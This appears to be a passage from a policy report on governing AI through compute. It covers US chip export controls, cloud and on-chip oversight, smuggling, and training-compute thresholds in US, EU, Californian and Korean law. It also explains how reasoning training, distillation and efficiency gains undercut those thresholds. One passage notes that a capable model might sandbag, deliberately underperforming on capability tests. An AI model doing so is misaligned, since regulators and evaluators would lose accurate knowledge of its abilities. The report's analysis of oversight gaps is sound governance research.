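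American companies disliked the limits on sales to friendly countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected that the rule applied regardless of what the chips were for or how few of them a customer connected. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the bureau announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release was itself a rule, according to Pillsbury, a law firm.

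A replacement took much longer. The bureau sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) records. The diffusion rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026, when the bureau formally removed most of it, including the control on model parameters. No developer had to comply with that control, so there is no evidence on whether it would have worked.

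### Sales to China since January 2026

The US government has meanwhile relaxed its policy on selling chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. The bureau now decides applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and its memory can move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's TPP is more than three times the threshold at which the bureau presumed refusal in 2022. The new test also includes memory speed, which the earlier formulas left out.

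To get a licence, exporters have to meet several conditions. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders from American customers. The number of units of a chip it sends to China cannot exceed half the number it has sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

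The volume limit depends on American sales, so it could allow a very large number of chips into China if the American market is large enough. It will keep China behind the United States in H200s, but it does not keep Chinese computing power below any level that anyone has judged dangerous. The limit therefore suits a government concerned mainly with its lead over China, but not one worried about what anyone might do with enough chips.

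The policy may also make it easier for a Chinese company to get a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, because the presumption of refusal still applies to Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Some companies seem to have doubted that this older restriction still applied after the diffusion rule collapsed. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the bureau issued guidance in May 2026 to confirm that it did.

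### Rented chips and the duties of cloud companies

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted renting out remote access to advanced chips. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country access to a "significant volume" of computing power. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its operator needs a licence too. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days to get one. Both operators and exporters must investigate who owns their customers.

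Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, which is about 760 H200s or 2,400 A100s. That is small for frontier AI. At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H200s would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work over a network. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres. It could use them to run many copies of a finished model, but they would not help much in training one very large model.

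The bureau also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought chips were too likely to be diverted from there. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies that rent out computing power should help governments enforce AI rules, much as banks help detect money laundering. A cloud company could verify its customers' identities, record how much computing they use, check whether they have reported large training runs, and cut off those that break the law.

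How well this works depends on what a cloud company can find out about its customers. Heim and colleagues conclude that billing records and basic technical data probably allow the company to distinguish a large training run from the use of a finished model, and to estimate the computing power used. The company normally cannot tell what data a customer is using, or whether the customer has tested the model for dangerous abilities, without inspecting the customer's code and data, which many customers would rightly object to. Heim and colleagues suggest developing special hardware and software that would let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else.

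President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to put part of this into practice. In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In September it proposed that American developers and data centre owners report their own large training runs and computing clusters every quarter. The department had not finalised either proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

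The September proposal would have been more useful for safety. Under the November 2026 rule, a cloud company has to find out whether a customer is Chinese and how much computing power it uses. An American developer can use a hundred times as much without anyone needing a licence. For this reason, Heim and colleagues had recommended extending record-keeping to American customers. They also noted that some leading developers run their own data centres, so these companies would have to report their own suspicious training runs. A government would need some way to check, such as an audit of the data centre.

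### Location checks and other features on the chip

Some of this checking could be built into the chips. The simplest idea is a location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That is too imprecise to identify a building, but checks from several servers could show that a chip sold to Brazil was not in Brazil. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on chips that need an export licence.

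Other proposals go further. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique number and listing its owner in a registry, which inspectors could compare with the chips they find. He also describes a scheme in which auditors send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an unreported training run. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting how many chips can connect to one another, so that customers could use small groups of chips but could not assemble enough to train a frontier model. They also discuss chips that would start a very large training run only if several parties approved it.

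All of these need tamper-resistant hardware, since the owner has the chip and may have years to try to break its protections. Customers may also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government can monitor or switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained any such feature, and Nvidia said it did not. Location checks seem the most practical of these ideas, because they reveal little about the customer's work and address a problem that already exists.

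### Smuggling and the progress of Chinese developers

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, that is around a million chips in total.

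Even if far fewer than a million chips went undetected, that would weaken one of the four arguments for controlling hardware, that it is easy to detect. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a server fits in a crate, and a shipment to a real company in Malaysia looks the same whether or not someone plans to send it on to China. The US government can also do little to inspect data centres in China.

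American politicians have focused on Megaspeed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that the company made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia's chips, some of which may have gone to China. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that House Democrats have asked for records on whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and returned on 23 November, NPR reported. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he testified that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules, and Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

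Chinese developers' progress is harder to interpret. In December 2024, DeepSeek impressed many people with V3, a model trained on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 was the faster successor to the A800, with similarly slowed links between chips, and it was legal to sell in China until the 2023 rule. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to reduce the data the chips had to exchange. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 limits were badly drawn, but it does not show that a stricter rule would have failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

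By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. This might mean that the controls made little difference, or that Chinese developers would have caught up without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, which had a large gap for most of their existence, first for the A800 and H800 and then for rented chips. The controls have also given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic manufacturers such as Huawei. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*), but Chinese companies have little reason to comply.

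The November 2026 rule formally closes the rental gap and already seems to be affecting business. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud deals that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may respond by training their models at home and running them abroad.

### What the chips are used for

The same chips can recommend videos, predict the weather or train a model that designs pathogens. The bureau made this point in 2022 when it stopped trying to separate civilian from military buyers. Yet its November 2026 rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use to suggest products. A Chinese shopping company could rent thousands of chips under this exemption and use some of them to train a language model. The cloud company might notice the different pattern of work if it were looking,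 but it would lose a large customer by reporting it.

Hardware rules are more promising for regulating a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research. An American regulator that received reports from data centres could learn of the training run even if no product went on sale, which would not happen under most of the EU's or California's duties. But the regulator would learn only that a large run had taken place, and would still have to ask the developer what the model could do and whether anyone was supervising it. Proposed limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research would need much more detailed records.

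Controls on chips and cloud computing are much less useful when a developer distils a large model into a small one and publishes it. Training the large model needed a big data centre, so a regulator with good records would probably know about it. Training the small one might take a few hundred chips for a few weeks and look like thousands of ordinary commercial jobs. As developers need less computing power for a given level of ability, the number of dangerous models that can be trained on so few chips may grow. Once the small model is public, people can run it on a few chips or even a good gaming computer, and Sastry and colleagues deliberately leave computing on that scale out of their proposals.

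Distillation also weakens the controls on China. A Chinese developer with few chips can pay for access to an American model and train a smaller model on its answers. The American developer has already done the most expensive part of the work on chips that never left the United States. No exporter has shipped anything, and buying answers from a finished model is different from renting the hardware to build one. The American developer is in the best position to notice distillation, because it can see when a customer asks millions of unusually varied questions. A law meant to prevent distillation would therefore have to put duties on that developer.

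## Training compute as the legal line, from 2023

Starting in 2023, lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento used the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training to define the most capable models, so that they could put duties only on the developers of those models. A model's abilities could not be tested before it was trained, and a list of named companies would soon have gone out of date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* identifies President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, as the first government measure to define models this way.

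### Scaling laws and the formula 6ND

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its "loss" measures how wrong its predictions are. Researchers who trained models of many sizes found that loss falls smoothly with more compute, provided the number of parameters and the amount of training text increase together. They call these patterns scaling laws.

Compute predicts a model's abilities, which are what legislators care about, less well than it predicts loss. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, but scores on an arithmetic test jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. A developer can therefore use a scaling law to estimate roughly how well its next model will predict text, but not whether the model will be able to help design a pathogen. A legal line based on compute depends only on the weaker claim that dangerous new abilities will probably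 appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

For most language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, for a total of about six.

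Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU's line of 10^25 but less than half the American line of 10^26.

Another way to estimate compute is from the hardware. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, 10,000 of them would need 20 weeks to train Llama 3.1 405B, or about a year at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

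### The lines that governments drew

Executive Order 14110 had two definitions of the models it covered. The first defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. A developer could not be sure in advance whether this covered its next model, so the order told the Commerce Department to write precise technical conditions and supplied a second, temporary definition until then.

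Under the temporary definition, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also required anyone with a computing cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations a second, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, to report its location and computing power. A cluster of that size needs roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and at full speed it could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

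Developers above the line had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. They did not need permission to train or release models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies about industries that support national defence. This helps explain why the order required reports.

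The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024. That September, it proposed quarterly reports that would have covered the past quarter and plans for the next six months, according to the Federal Register (2024). The proposal kept the compute threshold for models but raised the connection speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits a second, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). Because these duties depended on training, they would have covered a powerful model even if its developer never released it. The proposal lapsed when President Trump revoked the order.

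Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the European Commission, but under Article 52 it can argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It considers criteria such as the quality of the training data and the number of users, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

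South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also applies safety duties to AI systems trained with more than a set amount of compute. Parliament left the amount to a presidential decree, and the government's 2025 draft set it at 10^26 floating-point operations.

| Measure | Line, in training operations | What crossing it sets off | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports on training plans, security and test results | Commerce Department |
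| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10^25, as a presumption the provider can contest | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10^26, if training also cost more than $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut down, yearly audit and a ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | A state agency and board for the operations, the legislature for the cost |
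| South Korea's AI Basic Act (2026) | 10^26 in the 2025 draft decree | Risk assessment and reduction, and a system for responding to incidents | The government, by decree |

The compute thresholds for general-purpose models differ by at most a factor of ten, but the duties they trigger range from answering a questionnaire to withholding a product. Compute is a crude measure, but that matters less when a mistake only makes a developer file an unnecessary report.

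### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) base their defence of compute lines on this point. They accept that compute is only a rough proxy for risk, but claim that it is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

One advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate compute in advance, so a regulator can require good security before training starts. Cloud companies can also check a developer's figure from the chips the developer rents, without learning its trade secrets.

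Evading a compute threshold also has a drawback for the developer, since using less compute with the same training method produces a worse model. If a law depended on test scores instead, a developer could train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the underlying ability. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

A compute threshold also spares small developers, because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few universities or start-ups would spend that much on one model.

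Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer whose training compute exceeds the line notifies the regulator and tests the model, and the test results determine most of the safeguards the model needs. If the model proves harmless, the developer can drop precautions it took during training. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before starting a full risk assessment. Heim and Koessler do not want compute to trigger most AI rules, such as those on hiring or copyright.

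A compute threshold above the largest existing models covers few developers and concentrates on models whose abilities nobody has seen, but it may miss models that are already dangerous. Setting the threshold below existing models leaves a margin for error but burdens many companies whose models turn out to be harmless. The American order set its threshold above existing models, at 10^26 operations, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that exceeded it. The EU's lower threshold fell among existing models and already covered a few, probably including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

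Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They argue that later training usually adds about 1% to the total, and that developers modify models too often to recalculate the total each time. A recital in the EU Act, by contrast, also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data if they are meant to improve the model before release.

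The recital seems closer to what legislators care about. Heim and Koessler themselves cite research that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They suggest that a regulator could set the line about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. That is reasonable, but it gives up some of the precision that makes compute attractive.

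Their argument is persuasive for reporting and testing, but less so for expensive duties. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* is more sceptical but takes a similar view. It considers compute thresholds adequate for getting a few large companies to tell the government about their plans, but probably ineffective for rules that impose real costs on developers.

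### Hooker's objections and the replies

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds came from Sara Hooker, who then ran the research laboratory of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that existing thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Cohere published a policy primer based on her work, *The Limits of Thresholds*. The argument deserves an answer, although Cohere had a commercial interest in the question because it made some of the efficient small models that the essay praises.

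Hooker's main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon with 180 billion.

This example is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters, while the laws count operations. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but it was trained on fewer tokens, about 3.5 trillion compared with about 15 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10^23, so Falcon used about five times as much compute. Still, Llama 3 8B performed better with about a fifth of the compute, which is a real problem for a fixed compute threshold.

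Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress, not evasion, because once everyone has the better methods, the developer with the most compute can use them too. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most capable language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. These are good arguments if the law is meant to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, but they don't help once smaller models have the same ability, a problem the Transformer article says it does not address.

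Another objection is that no law adequately explains how to count training compute. Some models contain several specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Hooker recommends counting the training of all the experts, but the laws did not specify whether to. Products may also combine several models, each below the line. Sometimes one developer publishes a model and another continues training it, and neither may know the total compute used.

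The American line for biological models was especially easy to avoid. It applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could keep such data below half of the total and be subject to the 10^26 line instead of the 10^23 one. The lower line may also have been in the wrong place, since at least one model, xTrimoPGLM, had exceeded it sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute line makes sense in biology, where data quality matters more and specialised tools need about a hundredth of the compute.

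They reply that the details of how compute is counted hardly matter because the largest training runs grow about fourfold each year. This is true of a model far above the line, but a developer whose total is close to 10^26 has good reason to choose the counting method that puts the total just below it.

Hooker also complains that no government explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* partly explains the American figure, noting that the most capable models of the time had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, so 10^26 was a step beyond anything anyone had studied. The order therefore deliberately covered no existing general-purpose model, which Hooker counts against it. But this reasoning supports any figure slightly above the largest existing model, and the number needs to change as those models grow.

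Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Each year regulators would rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10%. The EU defines the risk of poverty similarly, as an income below 60% of the median, so the threshold rises with incomes. A relative threshold would give regulators a predictable workload, which a fixed one probably will not. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26.

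A developer cannot know before training whether its model will be in the top 5% of that year's releases, so the line cannot trigger precautions during training. Including test scores in the index would also mean testing every model to rank it. A start-up might be able to afford a cheap public benchmark, but a serious test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would be very expensive. Heim and Koessler mention a simpler version, which would set the line at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. Developers could estimate before training whether they would cross it, as long as the developer of the largest model disclosed its figure.

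### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have attached much heavier duties to a compute threshold. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. From 2026, the developer would also have needed an independent audit every year.

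SB 1047 would have barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If that risk existed, the developer also could not have used the model for anything except training, testing or complying with the law. The bill would therefore have restricted a dangerous model that a company kept for its own AI research, while the EU Act might not.

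Much of the argument was about which developers the bill would cover. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reports that Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly resisted the bill. Opponents argued that it would stifle innovation, and legislators responded partly by narrowing the criteria for coverage.

The version that the state Senate passed in May still included the alternative performance test, which could have covered a small distilled model with the abilities of a large one. The Assembly replaced that test with the $100 million cost requirement. After that change, a supporter's *Guide to SB 1047*, on the blog thezvi, said the law would not apply to smaller companies unless they spent $100 million on training, spent $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model, or rented out a very large cluster.

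The cost requirement reassured start-ups but would have weakened the law over time. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. They cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could have used nearly 3 × 10^26 operations without spending enough for the law to apply.

The amended version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also assigned responsibility for modified models. A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The original developer's duties would have extended to "derivatives", which included copies that someone else had fine-tuned with less compute. This worried developers who publish their models, because they cannot control what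 other people do with the copies.

Read literally, however, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals costs far less. The final text therefore seems to have left out the cheapest and most worrying modifications, though the drafters probably did not intend this.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) said a central question was whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and compute or on its actual risks. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic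 functions. But he rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting.

The bill used both size and actual risk, so the two were not strict alternatives. Size determined which developers had to assess their models, and the bill banned release if the risk was unreasonable. A law based only on actual risk would still need a way to decide which models to test. The Transformer article argues that testing all of them would be ruinous for start-ups, the companies that opponents of the bill most wanted to protect.

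Newsom's objection was stronger for the duties that applied before any test. A developer would have needed a shutdown system and a yearly audit because of its model's size and cost, even if the model proved harmless. His point about smaller models is also correct, but it is a reason to add rules for them, and the veto meant that the bill regulated neither large nor small models.

The objection about high-risk settings is the least convincing, because it makes sense for a biased hiring tool but not for a criminal who gets help with a cyberattack from an ordinary chatbot. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but mostly requires developers to publish and report information. This suggests SB 1047's duties were a bigger obstacle than its compute threshold.

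### Who may change the number, and how fast

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, and legislators first have to decide whether to raise or lower it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, a threshold set at 10^26 in October 2023 would have to fall to about 6 × 10^24 by October 2026 to keep covering models of the same ability. It would have to rise to about 6 × 10^27, a thousand times the lower figure, to keep pace with the largest models at the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler report.

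The lower line makes sense if legislators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping to make a weapon, and the higher one if they are worried about abilities nobody has seen before. Better defences may also make a given ability less dangerous over time. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so Heim and Koessler think its line should rise with them. But Article 51 requires the Commission to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, without specifying how either should affect the figure. Cheaper hardware lets more companies cross the line without making a model trained with 10^25 operations any more dangerous.

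American export controls had this problem in the 1990s. They defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second, and ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit. The Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years afterwards.

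If Congress writes a figure into a statute, only Congress can change it. Congress can instead let an agency set the figure, but the agency usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years. A White House review of an economically significant rule typically adds several more months. An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause", and Congress can shorten them by statute, but a faster process gives companies and outside experts less opportunity to point out mistakes.

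The agency also needs clear authority. Until 2024, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a judge now decides which interpretation is best. Suppose Congress passed a law that, like the May version of SB 1047, covered models whose performance equalled that of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If an agency then announced that 2 × 10^25 operations were now enough to reach that performance, a developer could argue that Congress had never authorised it to set such a figure. Congress can avoid this dispute by expressly telling the agency to set and update the number. A very broad authorisation could also be challenged, on different grounds, because some justices want to limit how much policymaking Congress can delegate to agencies.

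An executive order avoids most of this delay, but a new president can revoke it in a day, as Trump did. The EU's procedure is slower and harder to undo. The Commission adopts an amendment called a delegated act, which takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within a set period. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to reset the number of operations every year from 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The $100 million requirement would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation.

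Letting an agency change the compute threshold may not be enough if training compute stops being a good measure of a model's power. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below the threshold could become as powerful as those above it if its user spends far more compute on running it. An agency that may only raise or lower the training threshold could not count that extra compute. The European Commission has more discretion because it can designate a model below 10^25 based on its capabilities.

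## How well training compute tracks capability, 2024 to 2026

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, developers spent 90–99% of a model's training compute on pre-training, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind newsletter, argues that this relationship has been breaking down. Developers can now make a model much more capable in several ways that add little to the training compute regulators count.

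### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known "reasoning model". To make one, a developer gives a pre-trained model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions. The model tries each problem many times, and the developer uses a form of reinforcement learning to adjust its parameters so that the reasoning that led to correct answers becomes more likely. The trained model works through a problem at length before answering, so it also needs more inference compute.

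Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, the earlier model that OpenAI probably used as its starting point. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of very hard science questions and 50% on difficult competition maths, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published the figures.

The evidence from DeepSeek is firmer because the company publishes more about its methods. Its R1-Zero model's score on an American school maths contest rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A law that adds up all training operations would therefore count R1-Zero as having only about 20% more training compute than the model it started from.

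California's law includes reinforcement learning in the total, but that doesn't solve this problem, because an operation used for reasoning training can improve a model far more than one used for pre-training. The problem might shrink as developers do more reasoning training. Epoch AI found that compute for such training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If that continued for long, the total would rise quickly and more reasoning models would exceed the legal thresholds.

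The legal thresholds do not count inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that a developer can usually train a model with about 100 times less compute and get similar results if the model uses 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer. A model that took 10^24 operations to train might match one that took 10^26. A company with millions of customers could not afford this for every question, but a laboratory working on a few research problems could, as could an attacker looking for one valuable software flaw.

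The best score on an index that combines many tests grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Growth sped up in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. That timing is consistent with reasoning models causing the speedup, but developers were also buying many more chips.

### Distillation and better algorithms

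Distillation lets a developer reuse compute it has already used to train another model. A small "student" model is trained on the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. These are much more informative than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Meta used distillation for its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models. Epoch AI notes that current policies typically count only the student's training compute, although the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn.

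Better algorithms reduce the compute that a developer needs even without a teacher. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that comes to

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. It is also less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier, yet DeepSeek reported that its model did better than Meta's on most standard tests. R1-Zero took about 4 × 10^24 operations, including its reinforcement learning, and was also well below both thresholds.

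*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needed 10^26 operations would need about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later (10^26 ÷ 36). Older research estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months, or improved only about 2.5-fold a year.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. If the first model to reach some level used far more compute than it needed, progress will look very fast when the next model matches it with less. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones. A developer with few chips may therefore gain less than the average suggests.

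Finding a better algorithm can take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists the compute used to develop methods in Meta's and DeepSeek's open models. It gives about 6 × 10^20 operations for FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory. This is less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26, so a limit on training runs of that size would not have prevented the discovery.

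### Many sites and many models

Developers can also spread a training run over several data centres. Normally the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then shares only the overall change. In the researchers' tests, this matched the results of ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That took only about 6 × 10^22 operations, so it is weak evidence about whether the method would work for a frontier model.

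Splitting a training run between sites doesn't reduce the total number of operations, so a developer whose run exceeds the compute threshold still has the same duties. But it makes the run harder to detect. President Biden's order required companies to report a computing cluster only if it was in a single data centre and exceeded a set capacity, so a developer could have stayed below that capacity at each of several sites.

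Using many small models together is a bigger problem for legal compute thresholds. Suppose a small model finds a flaw in a program on 5% of its attempts. If 100 copies try independently and another program can check the answers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. Real attempts are not fully independent, and many tasks have no reliable check. Still, the group may do something that one copy rarely could, even though no model's training compute has increased. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that the EU's rules apply to "models", a reasonable choice when legislators made it, but that systems and agents may now be significant sources of risk.

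### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many of these took considerably less, and some advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, Kaplan also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

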